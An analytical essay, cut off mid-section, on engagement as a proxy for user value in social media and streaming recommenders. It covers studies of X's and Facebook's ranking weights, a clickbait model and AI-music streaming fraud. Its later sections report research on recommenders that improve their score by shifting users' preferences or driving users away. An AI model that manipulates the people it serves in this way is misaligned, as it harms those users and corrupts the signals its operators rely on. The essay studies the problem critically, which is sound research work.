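Both models predict a gap between what people engage with and what they say they want when asked (their stated preferences). In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) measured this gap on Twitter, now X, in February 2023. They had 806 American users install a browser extension that hid and recorded the first ten posts Twitter's engagement-based ranking selected for each user. They also collected the ten most recent posts from the accounts each person followed, as a reverse-chronological baseline. Participants then saw the posts in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted Twitter to show them posts like it.

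The table gives the differences between the two feeds in standard deviations, measured within the chronological feed.

| Engagement feed compared with chronological feed | All posts | Political posts |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see posts like this | +0.06 | -0.18 |

If the ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 would mean that the average post in the engagement feed was angrier than about 68% of posts in the chronological one. Posts in the engagement feed were also more partisan and more hostile towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24 standard deviations in each case. After reading them, people felt worse about their opponents (-0.17) and slightly better about their own side (+0.08). They also felt happier, angrier, sadder and more anxious, although the researchers had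 expected only happiness to rise and the other three emotions to fall.

Across all posts, users said they preferred what the engagement ranking chose, but only slightly: its average post would rate higher than about 52% of the chronological ones. They liked its political posts less than those in the chronological feed. Engagement was therefore a weak but usable proxy for stated preference overall and a bad one for politics, where the anger was also greatest. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the engagement ranking, so a team that looked only at time spent would have had no reason to treat political posts differently.

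Milli and colleagues also tried ranking by stated preference. They took the roughly twenty posts from each person's two feeds and kept the ten that the person most wanted to see. The resulting feed was happier, less angry and less partisan than the engagement feed, and it contained less animosity. But nearly all of the drop in partisanship came from removing posts by the other side, and nearly all of the drop in animosity came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the engagement feed. Readers' feelings about either side didn't differ significantly between this feed and the engagement feed.

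This tilt towards agreeable views may partly reflect the small pool of posts. The engagement ranking had picked about half of them, and civil posts from political opponents may have been scarce. A variant that broke ties in favour of posts without animosity towards opponents greatly reduced such hostility without showing people more of their own side. Earlier research on Facebook found the opposite tilt for groups defined by race or religion. Ranking by engagement increased exposure to the user's own group, and ranking by stated preference reduced it. People may favour their own political side more deliberately than they favour their own race or religion.

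### Can the answers be trusted?

Economists have traditionally trusted people's choices over their answers, because giving an answer commits them to nothing. A participant may say they don't want angry political posts because it sounds better. If that were the main explanation, participants should also have rejected attacks on their opponents, but the feed built from their answers kept those posts. Each question was also about a particular post, which leaves less room for self-flattery than asking whether someone likes outrage in general. Milli and colleagues can't rule out that some participants tired of the questions. Their sample was also younger and more Democratic than Twitter's American users.

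Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, tried to reduce answers meant to make participants look good by asking them to curate a news feed for an invented person instead of themselves. Participants said they wanted high-quality news, but they often engaged with posts from sources that NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, considers unreliable. The feeds they built used better sources than a feed that maximized engagement, and participants found them more satisfying. But people curating for someone else may choose what they think that person ought to read. The study also can't show how common the gap between stated preferences and engagement is, because it covered only 20 people aged 18 to 24 and excluded those who showed no gap.

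The chronological feed is also an imperfect baseline, because the algorithm influences which accounts users choose to follow. In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American X users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026). Moving people to the algorithmic feed increased their engagement and shifted some of their political opinions in a conservative direction. Moving people the other way had no comparable effect. *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, a summary on Fabio Giglietto's website, explains that the algorithm had led users to follow conservative activist accounts, whose posts kept appearing after the algorithm was off.

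Years of engagement ranking had therefore partly shaped the chronological feeds that Milli and colleagues collected in 2023. If that ranking had already led people to follow angrier accounts, the comparison understates how much anger ranking adds in the long run.

### Values and amplification

People's basic values are more stable than their preference for one post, which is still fairly close to the moment of scrolling. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, compared feeds with these values. They recruited 715 American users of X in September and October 2024 and asked how important each of 19 basic values was to them, such as caring, tradition and preserving nature. A language model trained on human judgements labelled the values that posts expressed. The researchers used posts from the accounts each person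 followed to estimate which values made a post more likely to appear in the algorithmic "For You" feed, an effect they call amplification.

They then calculated rank correlations between each person's values and those in the posts. A correlation of 1 means the 19 values are in the same order on both lists, 0 means the orders are unrelated, and -1 means one list is the reverse of the other. Followed accounts matched users' values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.302. The average for amplification was -0.150, which means the ranking favoured posts that matched users' values less.

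| Correlation with users' own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Amplification, main study | -0.229 | -0.041 |
| Amplification, replication | -0.199 | +0.037 |
| Posts they liked | +0.254 | +0.222 |
| Posts they reposted | +0.408 | +0.284 |
| Posts they replied to | -0.070 | +0.056 |

The party difference held up in the replication, but the negative correlation for Republicans didn't. It is therefore fair to say that the algorithm worked against the values of the Democrats in these samples, while for Republicans the correlation is about zero. The algorithm amplified posts about following rules, tradition and the safety and stability of society, and demoted posts about caring and dependability. Participants noticed some of this. Democrats saw a weaker match between the algorithm and their values than Republicans did, but both groups overestimated the match.

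The replies in the lower half of the table suggest an explanation. People liked and reposted posts that fitted their values, but their replies had almost no relation to those values. Replies made up only 6.8% of the interactions, but in X's published 2023 weights a predicted reply counted up to 27 times as much as a predicted like. Someone who replies to posts to argue with them may therefore get more such posts, and replying to those may lead the algorithm to show still more.

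Stanford University's announcement of the study, *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage*, makes the stronger claim that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. The correlations for likes and reposts show the opposite, so the claim depends on replies. Only 6.8% of the 961 labelled interactions, which came from 149 people, were replies, and that leaves about 65, a small sample for comparing two parties.

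The study is also observational, as Epstein told 404 Media (*X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, 2026). The researchers did not randomly change the reply weight to measure its effect on feeds. The party difference might arise because Democrats argue more with posts they dislike, or because X has more right-wing content for them to dislike. Epstein and colleagues say their findings are consistent with the feedback loop and that others still need to test it causally.

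People may also flatter themselves when asked about their values, probably more than when asked about posts, because few will say that caring is unimportant to them. Since the algorithm demotes posts about caring, exaggerated answers would make the mismatch look worse than it is. People can also want to see posts that conflict with their values. Someone who cares about preserving nature may well want to hear about a plan to drill for oil in a national park. The lack of a match is still evidence about how well engagement works as a proxy. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), users re-ranked their feeds by the values they wanted to see, and the new order was uncorrelated with the engagement ranking.

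### X changes what a reply is worth

Twitter, now X, published its weights along with some of its code in the spring of 2023. On the first list, according to NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, a like was worth half a repost, a reply 27 reposts, and a reply that the post's author answered 75. Twitter soon replaced the list. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* gives the new weights as 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost and 13.5 for a reply. This cut the value of a reply from 54 likes to 27, the ratio that Epstein and colleagues cite. They collected their feeds more than a year later, and platforms change such weights often, so the ratio may have been different by then.

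An early 2026 release of X's code apparently left out the weights, but the August 2026 version includes them. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walkthrough of that version, lists weights of 0.5 for a like and 5 for a reply. For an original post by a "mutual", someone the user follows who follows them back, the code adds 15 to the reply weight, for a total of 20.

How much these weights matter depends on how likely each action is. In an invented example that considers only the like and reply terms of the score, a user has a 10% chance of liking a post and a 0.5% chance of replying to it.

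| Weights | Like term | Reply term | Reply's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, first list | 0.05 | 0.135 | 73% |
| 2023, revised list | 0.05 | 0.0675 | 57% |
| August 2026, most posts | 0.05 | 0.025 | 33% |
| August 2026, original post by a mutual | 0.05 | 0.10 | 67% |

X introduced the bonus for mutuals in July 2026. Engadget's *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* reported that Nikita Bier, then X's head of product, called it a small tweak and said that the reply section had felt like a "battleground" full of strangers. Bier gave a different reason on August 18, in response to news coverage of the study by Epstein and colleagues. He had stepped down by then but remained an adviser to the company, according to Engadget's *X's head of product is leaving the company one year after joining* (2026). In a statement that 404 Media quotes, Bier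 wrote that the reply predictor had been the largest reason people saw "ragebait", posts designed to make them angry. He said that X had known that "angry replies were causing people to see more of that content" and had therefore given the predictor a "15x boost" for posts by friends, and that ragebait had fallen by an order of magnitude.

Bier's account of the cause deserves some weight, because X can run experiments that outside researchers can't, and a former executive has little to gain from admitting that the company's reward led it to show people posts that angered them. The claimed improvement is harder to assess, because Bier didn't say how X measures ragebait or over what period it fell. The published code also makes the reply weight for mutuals four times the normal one, so "15x" may be a loose description of adding 15. Two reports, each from a single user, conflict on whether feeds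 improved. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* reports no such improvement in its reporter's own feed. Zvi did see one in July, when posts from followed accounts rose from 27% to 37% of the first 300 items.

The change fits the V + B model. If replies to friends track value better than replies to strangers do, the platform should give them more weight, just as it should give more weight to engagement with some publishers than with others. But the bonus depends on who wrote the post, not on what the reply is like, so a bitter argument with a cousin counts as much as congratulations on a new baby. A user who likes to argue with strangers is also still shown more strangers' posts, because each predicted reply to them has a weight of 5.

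### From replies to reading time

In October 2026, X's owner, Elon Musk, announced two further changes, according to Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm*. A new ranking model better predicts how long a user will spend on a post. A new retrieval model, which helps choose the posts to be ranked, searches for ones that people read to the end. X hasn't disclosed how much influence either model has compared with likes and replies.

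Reading time already had some influence on the score, because the August code gives each predicted second a weight of 0.004. If the model's output enters the score unscaled, 30 seconds of reading adds 0.12, the same as a 24% chance of a like or a 2.4% chance of a reply. A long explanation of a court ruling could benefit from that even if it starts no argument and gets few replies.

But people can spend time on a post without deciding to, whereas they have to decide to write a reply. When Twitter published its weights in 2023, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan was glad to find no sign that its algorithm predicted whether users would pause on a post while scrolling. He warned in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* that optimizing for such signals amplifies trashy content that people can't help staring at, even if they would never repost it. In Kleinberg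 and colleagues' terms, longer reading can come from a higher q or a higher p. With the announcement, Musk posted a chart of rising time spent on X, which would look the same in either case.

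## How does content change when creators respond to the reward?

The weights in a value model determine which of the available posts people see. They also affect which posts people write, because anyone who wants an audience can find out what the feed rewards and produce more of it. The reward Facebook introduced in 2018 is an unusually well-documented example, largely because a former employee, Frances Haugen, leaked internal documents about it in 2021.

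### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, Metz describes internal Facebook charts from late 2017 that show comments, likes and reshares falling. In their Wall Street Journal article *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, Hagey and Horwitz (2021) add that people had been writing fewer personal posts for years. Facebook's data scientists never fully explained the decline, but they suspected that the spread of professionally made video contributed to it.

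In January 2018 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, changed the goal he gave product managers from helping people find relevant content to helping them interact with friends and family. He cited research suggesting that passive viewing was worse for well-being than interacting with others, and he expected people to spend less time on Facebook but get more out of it. Another reason, given in internal training videos and memos, was to reverse the fall in engagement. The new reward, "meaningful social interactions" or MSI, therefore stood in for both users' well-being and the size of the company's audience.

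MSI awarded points for each interaction that a post prompted:

| Action | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, reshare without text, reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP | 30 |

Multipliers then adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

MSI did fairly well as a proxy for the company's goal. In tests in August 2018, time spent fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but comments declined more slowly than before and the number of daily users mostly improved. The evidence about users' own goals is mixed. In Facebook's repeated surveys that summer, many users felt that their feeds had got worse. But Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal comparison with a holdout group, which found that MSI increased the number of people reporting the highest satisfaction by 0.5%. They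 also cite a survey of 100,000 people that found no difference in general well-being between users with the new ranking and users held out from it for six months.

These results don't necessarily conflict. A holdout compares two rankings of the same supply of posts. If publishers start writing angrier posts because most users now have the new ranking, people in the holdout see some of those posts too, and the comparison misses that part of the harm. Cunningham and colleagues mention that many publishers report effects of ranking that experiments on individual users don't capture.

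### What publishers and political parties reported

In the autumn of 2018 Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, emailed a senior Facebook official to complain that the most divisive posts were the ones that spread. His example was one of BuzzFeed's own lists, "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying". It drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. If Facebook counted every comment as significant, the comments alone earned as many points as 480,000 likes. BuzzFeed's videos and its articles about animals and self-care had trouble reaching anyone. Peretti wrote that his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform".

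Political parties made similar complaints. In an internal report from April 2019, two Facebook researchers wrote that one Polish party's social media team estimated its posts had gone from an even split of positive and negative to 80% negative. The team attributed the change to the new algorithm. Spanish parties told the researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and that they tried to avoid such attacks but used what worked. Parties in Taiwan and India told them similar things. Some European parties said they had changed their policy positions to do better on Facebook.

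All of these witnesses had a stake in the matter. BuzzFeed's traffic fell by 13% in the first half of 2018, and a party may find it convenient to blame an algorithm for its own attacks. The change also didn't reward every provocative publisher, since the right-wing site Breitbart lost 46% of its traffic in the same period. Nieman Lab (2021) cites a 2019 report which found that the change had pushed up articles on abortion, religion and guns. It also cites a report from 2017, before MSI, which found that highly political publishers were already especially good at making readers angry. The parties' accounts are still fairly strong evidence about incentives, because parties in several countries described the same pressure and admitted to something that made them look bad. How much nastier politics became as a result is much less certain.

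Facebook's own data scientists took the complaints seriously and warned in a memo of "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news. They concluded that the heavy weight on reshares amplified angry voices. Facebook's spokesman Andy Stone replied to the Journal that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, and that some partisan divisions had been growing long before social media existed. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people will find ways to exploit any optimization, and that the company had a team to track down such cases.

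### Five likes for an angry face

Emoji reactions predate MSI. In the Washington Post investigation *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, Merrill and Oremus (2021) used the leaked documents to trace the weight of the angry reaction.

| Date | Weight of "angry", in likes | Other reactions |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | Also 5 |
| 2018 | 4 | Also 4 |
| 2020 | 1.5 | Also 1.5 |
| September 2020 | 0 | "Love" and "sad" rise to 2 |

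In 2017, Facebook reasoned that choosing an emoji takes slightly more effort than tapping "like", so it probably indicates a stronger response. But in weighting emoji reactions, Facebook treated all strong responses as good ones. Zuckerberg once encouraged users to tap "angry" to show they disliked something, although doing so made Facebook show them more posts of that kind.

By 2019, Facebook's data scientists had found that angry reactions were much more common on political misinformation, toxic political posts, low-quality news and anti-vaccine posts. That year, staff proposed reducing the weight of angry reactions in the ranking algorithm, but the company decided at the last minute not to distinguish between emotions. It cut the weight to zero in 2020, after further research found that people consistently disliked getting angry reactions to their own posts. Users then saw less misinformation,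 disturbing content and graphic violence, and their level of activity did not change.

Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objects that the Post's article gives the impression that Facebook singled out anger, when the extra weight applied to all five new reactions. Weekly counts in a 2020 document support the objection. Users gave 63 billion likes, 11 billion "love" reactions and 429 million "angry" ones. With each reaction worth five likes, "love" would have contributed 55 billion points and "angry" about 2 billion. Anger was a tiny part of the total reward, but it was concentrated on a few posts and could matter a great deal to their authors.

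Creators could exploit other weights too. A comment of just "yes" or a full stop once counted as much as 15 likes, so pages could gain reach by asking for one (a case of adversarial Goodhart). Facebook stopped counting single-character comments in the same round of changes. To encourage live video, it used a weight of up to 600, which helped several low-quality videos spread extremely fast. Penalties didn't reliably limit the spread of such posts. The average post scored a few hundred, but a data scientist found in 2019 that scores had no upper limit and that a few reached a billion, so halving one of those scores would still leave the post at the top of the feed.

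### Political posts and posts with very high reach

One component of MSI, "downstream MSI", raised a post's score if the system predicted that people further down a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it. Early tests showed that reducing this component for political and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, then proposed extending it to other topics. According to her memo of April 2020, Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but would not launch it if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact", so the company was using the proxy to judge a change meant to repair it.

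In August 2021, Facebook said it was gradually expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political posts. Cunningham and colleagues quote a more sweeping internal description from the same year, in which the company removed "all weight" from those two predictions when ranking civic content. Two other platforms at their workshop also ranked civic and health posts differently. Backstrom said the downsides of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits for sensitive subjects such as politics.

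Reach and value also diverged outside politics. In 2020 Facebook asked users whether particular posts were good or bad for the world. Cunningham and colleagues report that posts with very high reach, especially the top 1% or 2%, were rated "bad for the world" more often than average and "good for the world" less often. This looks like extremal Goodhart, but there are other possible explanations. A post with high reach is seen by people it wasn't written for, and they may judge it more harshly. Former employees have also claimed that Facebook chose this question because the answers correlated with its measures of misinformation.

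Facebook trained a model to predict which posts users would call bad for the world and demoted them. Roose, Isaac and Frenkel (2020) report in *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* that this reduced objectionable content but people opened Facebook less often. The team then demoted a larger set of posts less strongly. More of the objectionable posts stayed in people's feeds, but sessions and time spent didn't fall, and the company approved this version. A spokesman told the New York Times that Facebook never changes the feed solely because of the effect on time spent. Comparing this test with the angry reaction suggests that how much engagement a platform loses by improving content depends heavily on which signal it changes and by how much.

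### What Feed ranks now

By June 2026 Facebook's feed was predicting a wider range of behaviour. For posts from friends, Pages and groups, Meta lists predictions such as whether a user will scroll past a post, open it in full screen, look at who liked it, or follow a link and stay on the other site. Another is whether the user has a "strong intent" to interact with a particular connection, which is close to the 2018 aim. For posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* includes viewing time, likes, shares, screenshots and clicks on the "X". Neither list is complete or gives any weights, so they don't show how much a comment counts today or whether political posts still get separate treatment.

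Feeds have shifted away from posts by friends and family. Meta's *Widely Viewed Content Report* (2026) found that recommended posts made up 36.6% of views in American feeds in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 20.2% for posts from friends. Friends write partly for each other, but people who depend on recommendation have more reason to study what the ranking rewards. *Tired of AI slop?* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Facebook has begun to let users describe in their own words what they want to see. These instructions only supplement the engagement signals.

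### A model of clickbait and quality

The Facebook documents are full of creators who added provocation, but they can't show what the same creators would have done under a different reward. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, analyse this as a game. Each creator makes one post and chooses how much to invest in quality, which users like, and how much bait to add, which they dislike. Both increase engagement, but bait is the cheaper way to do it. The platform shows the user whichever post has the highest engagement among those the user would be willing to read, and the creator of that post earns 1. In the simplest version:

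engagement = quality + bait

user's benefit = baseline + quality − bait ÷ tolerance

creator's cost = quality + price of bait × bait

The baseline is what the user gets from a post made with no effort. Users read a post only if its benefit is at least zero, and those with a higher tolerance are less bothered by bait.

This condition is why quality and bait can rise together. Once a creator has added bait until the reader's benefit reaches zero, adding more will lose the reader unless the post also gets better. An article with a lurid headline may therefore contain careful reporting, because the reporting makes readers willing to put up with the headline.

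Suppose there are two creators, every user has a tolerance of 1, the baseline is 1 and adding bait takes no effort. A creator can add 1 unit of bait to a post with no quality before users refuse it. Each further unit of bait requires a unit of quality. Neither creator will put in more effort than the prize of 1 is worth, so a post can have at most 1 unit of quality and 2 units of bait. Any fixed choice below that maximum would lose to a rival who did slightly more, so in equilibrium (where neither creator can gain by changing strategy) both choose at random. Their posts are spread evenly between the maximum and a post with no quality and 1 unit of bait. Engagement ranges from 1 to 3, but users get zero benefit from every post.

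The table gives the averages for the post that the user sees, worked out from the equilibrium formulas of Immorlica and colleagues.

| Ranking rule | Quality | Bait | Engagement | User's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement, free bait | 0.67 | 1.67 | 2.33 | 0 |
| Engagement, bait at half the price of quality | 0.14 | 1.06 | 1.19 | 0.08 |
| Quality | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 | 1.67 |
| Random choice | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

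Immorlica and colleagues prove that whenever all users have the same tolerance and the baseline is positive, users do better with random recommendations than with engagement ranking, even though random recommendations give creators no reason to make any effort. If the baseline is zero or negative, users gain nothing under either rule. The result therefore seems more relevant to holiday photos, which are worth seeing even when creators put in little effort, than to investigative journalism. Ranking by quality is best for users in this case, but it is an idealized comparison because platforms can't observe quality directly.

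In the first two rows, average quality falls when bait takes more effort to make, because creators have to put some of their effort into bait to keep up with each other. Immorlica and colleagues infer that publishing the ranking formula might improve quality, since creators would no longer waste effort working out how to game it. But in this example users benefit slightly less when bait takes no effort, because the extra bait outweighs the extra quality. So even if publishing the formula improved the quality of posts, readers might not be better off.

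Differences between users affect which ranking method does better. If users fall into many groups with widely separated tolerances, each creator can realistically win only one small group, so creators gain less from investing in quality. Engagement ranking can then produce less engagement than quality ranking, which can't happen when users are all alike. When there are two groups and engagement is measured by session length, either engagement ranking or random choice can be better for users, depending partly on how far apart the groups are.

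The example also shows how a proxy can pass a test and later fail. Suppose the platform had first measured engagement when creators added no bait and posts differed only in quality. Each extra unit of engagement would have brought the user one extra unit of benefit, a slope of 1 in the V + B model. After creators adapt to engagement ranking with free bait, the slope is zero, even though users' tastes and the formula for engagement haven't changed.

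Immorlica and colleagues looked for the predicted link between quality and bait in a survey of Twitter feeds, using likes to represent quality and the tweeter's anger to represent bait. The correlation was weak in engagement-ranked feeds, at 0.13, and practically zero for non-political tweets in chronological feeds. This is thin support, partly because likes are themselves a form of engagement, so the result could simply mean that anger attracts likes. The model also assumes that users can judge a post before reading it. Real clickbait often works because they can't, so some readers end up worse off than if they had stayed away.

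### AI-generated music and fake listeners

Creators in this model have to put in effort to produce quality, and until recently every song took someone some work. Generative AI has greatly reduced that work, but its effect on a proxy depends on how people use it. Suppose a music service logs 1,000 plays in a day for each of three songs. The songwriter of the first moved the chorus to the opening seconds because the service counts a play after half a minute. Automated accounts produced every play of the second. A generative model made the third, and real people put it on while they cook.

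The songwriter is trying to earn the reward, so a different definition of a play would change what songwriters do. The automated plays are fake engagement, and reweighting can't make them informative, so the service has to find and delete them. The generated song has real listeners, and nobody has tricked them. But if the service established years ago that repeated plays predict whether listeners value its music, it did so with songs by human artists, and the relation may or may not be the same for generated songs.

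Deezer, a French streaming service, has published figures on the fully AI-generated tracks it detects. In November 2025 it was receiving over 50,000 a day, more than 34% of uploads (Deezer, 2025). Clubic's *Musique générée par IA* (2026) gives about 75,000 a day for April 2026, or 44%. A company press release, *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026), reports nearly 90,000 a day by October, more than half of all uploads on peak days. But these tracks account for only 1% to 3% of streams, and up to 85% of their streams in 2025 were fraudulent.

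The small share of streams doesn't prove that listeners reject AI music, because Deezer removes these tracks from its recommendations and editorial playlists. Deezer is also licensing its detection tool to other companies, so it benefits commercially from concern about the problem. Still, no other kind of music on Deezer is likely to have a similar rate of fraud. Dünya's *Müzik sektöründe yapay zekâ dolandırıcılığı patladı* puts fake streams across the whole catalogue at about 8% in the same year.

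However, most fake streams were probably of music not made by AI. If AI tracks made up 3% of streams and 85% of those were fake, fake AI streams would be about 2.6% of all streams, or roughly a third of the 8% that were fake. If AI tracks made up 1% of streams, that fraction would be about a tenth. These are rough estimates because they combine listening shares from 2026 with fraud rates from 2025.

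AI makes streaming fraud harder to notice. Dünya explains that fraudsters used to have many automated accounts play a few songs over and over, which produced conspicuous totals. Now they can generate hundreds of thousands of tracks and have each one played a little. They want royalties, which services pay largely from a shared pool, so every undetected fake stream takes money from other artists. Deezer withholds payment for the fake streams it catches. If a service missed them, its recommender would also learn from fake listening habits.

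It is hardest to judge how plays relate to value when AI tracks have a real audience. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that 74% of streaming users in eight countries thought their playlists contained no fully AI-generated music. Yet of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October 2026, nearly 57% had at least one such track in their playlists. These are different groups of people, and one track in a library of hundreds was enough to count, but many listeners evidently have AI music without knowing it. *Deezer/Ipsos survey reveals 1 in 2 users now have AI music* (Music Week, 2026) reports that 43% of streaming users in the same survey said they would skip fully AI-generated music without listening to it.

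Suppose one of those people has replayed a song thirty times and then learns that a machine made it. The replays were probably a good proxy for enjoyment in the moment, but they may have been a bad one for what the listener would choose on reflection. Deezer's chief executive, Alexis Lanternier, said in Reuters' *Deezer to launch AI music filter as survey finds user demand* that people replay AI songs they like as they would any other song, but feel much less attached to the artists behind them. If he is right, thirty replays of an AI song predict less interest in the artist's next album than thirty replays of a human band's song. Lanternier gave no figures, and weaker attachment to the artist doesn't necessarily mean the song itself is worth less to the listener. He also said that AI music brings value to users and that streams of it should earn royalties.

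### Labels for AI-made video

Video platforms face the same uncertainty about engagement with AI-made content. On December 2, 2026, Meta announced that Instagram and Facebook would limit the reach of unlabeled realistic AI-generated images, video and audio. Dupré (2026), in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*, reports that creators can regain eligibility for recommendations by adding the label or asking for a review, and that accounts that repeatedly break the rule will no longer appear in recommendations to new people. EconoTimes' *Meta Cuts Recommendation Reach for Unlabeled Realistic AI Content* (2026) notes that realistic video and audio already needed labels, so only the requirement for still images is new.

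The rule gives creators a reason to be honest about how they made a video but not to make a better one, since a labelled video can still win recommendations by holding people's attention. The labels could help Meta check its proxy, though. Meta could ask viewers whether they were glad to have seen AI-made and filmed videos with equal watch times, then give watch time less weight for whichever kind got worse answers. But labels alone would give it an incomplete sample of AI-made videos, because obviously unreal ones are exempt, including the AI-animated dramas about feuding fruit that Dupré describes as plaguing the internet.

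## How do users change under recommendations, and what does that do to the proxy?

Suppose a user clicks on half the home renovation posts she sees, and each post she sees closes 10% of the remaining gap between her click rate and 100%. The first post raises the rate from 50% to 55%. After ten posts it is 1 − 0.5 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 83%. Her click rate has risen because the system kept showing her the same topic, even though it learned nothing about the tastes she started with.

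A different system might reach 83% by working out what she already liked and showing her that, and the click logs would look much the same. A rising proxy can therefore mean that the system is matching users better or that it has changed what they like, which is called an induced preference shift. Such a shift isn't necessarily bad, since she may be glad to have discovered renovation. But it means the feed has altered the tastes that the platform is using clicks to measure.

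### An incentive to change the audience

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) points out that a recommender judged by how well it predicts clicks can improve its score either by making better predictions or by changing its users so that they are easier to predict. The paper uses "auto-induced distributional shift" to mean an algorithm changing the distribution of its own inputs. A recommender can cause this shift by changing individual users' interests, as in the renovation example, or by changing which users stay. If a news site's recommender promotes inflammatory articles that drive moderate readers away, its predictions may improve simply because the remaining readers are more alike.

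Most prediction systems optimize only for the next click, so they have no obvious incentive to change users for later gain. Krueger and colleagues tested how reliably this holds with a simple repeated game. One of the two moves loses the program half a point in the current round and gains it a full point in the next. This is like showing a post that gets fewer clicks today but makes the user easier to please tomorrow. The program was meant to maximize only its score in the current round, so it should never have made that move.

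Ordinary learning algorithms almost never made the forward-looking move. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop that trained many copies of the program in parallel and regularly replaced the worst 20% with copies of the best. With large groups of copies, the programs often made the move, even though the reward was unchanged. One reason is that the outer loop can favour copies that do well over several rounds. Q-learning, another standard algorithm, made the move 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs without any outer loop.

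Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news site in which seeing an article always increases a user's interest in its topic, and users visit more often if they like the top article. The outer loop made predictions improve faster, but users' interests and the mix of users also changed faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user was left. The outer loop caused extra change in users only when the recommender's accuracy was above 60%, which suggests that a system has to be fairly good before it can benefit from changing its users. They tried moving the programs between separate copies of the environment, so that no program would benefit from users it had changed. This largely solved the problem in the simple tests but didn't work well on the news site.

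A platform's launch tests resemble an outer optimization loop around the ranking model, because teams keep the changes that raise engagement. If a change raises clicks partly by altering what users like during a two-week test, the extra clicks count as an improvement, even if the ranking model optimizes only for the next click.

### Estimating the shift before launch

Before releasing a new recommender, a platform could try to predict how it would change users. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a method that needs only records of what users saw and chose. A neural network estimates a user's current preferences from that history, and an assumed rule converts those preferences into a probability of choosing each item on offer. Training adjusts the network until these probabilities fit the choices users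 made.

The network can then simulate users of a recommender that doesn't exist yet. The recommender offers a selection, the simulated user picks an item, and the pick is added to the user's history. Repeating these steps produces a forecast of how preferences would change.

Carroll and colleagues judge whether the change is a problem by comparing it with two paths they consider relatively safe: users keep their initial preferences, or their preferences develop as they would under random recommendations, which stand in for having no recommender. For each path, they score the new recommender by how engaging its chosen items would have been to a user on that path. The recommender scores badly if only the changed user would have enjoyed the items. They can add both scores to the reward during training.

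Testing the method requires knowing people's true preferences, so the experiments used simulated users. These users drift towards preferences that are convenient given what the feed offers. Some preferences also make users' choices less random, which lets a recommender get more engagement from those users.

| Recommender | Engagement | Value by initial preferences | Value by "natural" preferences |
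|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | -0.08 | -1.09 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Long-term optimization produced 31% more engagement than the short-sighted system, but the items had slightly negative value when judged by users' initial preferences. The short-sighted system shifted preferences in the same direction, but less. The penalty worked well in this setting. Carroll and colleagues call the resulting loss of engagement slight, which seems an understatement. The penalized system got 30% less engagement than the unpenalized long-term one and 8% less than the short-sighted one. For comparison, Kuaishou reported a 0.351% gain in time spent as a success.

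These figures come from training and scoring with full knowledge of how the simulated users worked. When Carroll and colleagues used the learned network for both training and scoring, the penalized system still ranked above the unpenalized one. But the unpenalized system's estimated total across the three measures was 7.17, while its true total was 3.36. A platform might therefore be able to tell which of two designs changes users more without knowing how much either one changes them.

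Random recommendations are also a debatable standard for how tastes change naturally. A month of random videos would probably change what somebody likes too, and few people would choose to develop their tastes that way.

### Which preferences should count?

The penalty discourages most change, although people often want their tastes to develop. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines what a system should optimize when its actions can change what a person wants. In the paper's main example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If the system shows him one, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. He would rate the first at -100 and each later one at +100, so the total is zero after two and positive after three.

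They compare eight ways of deciding which of Bob's preferences count. The table covers five of them.

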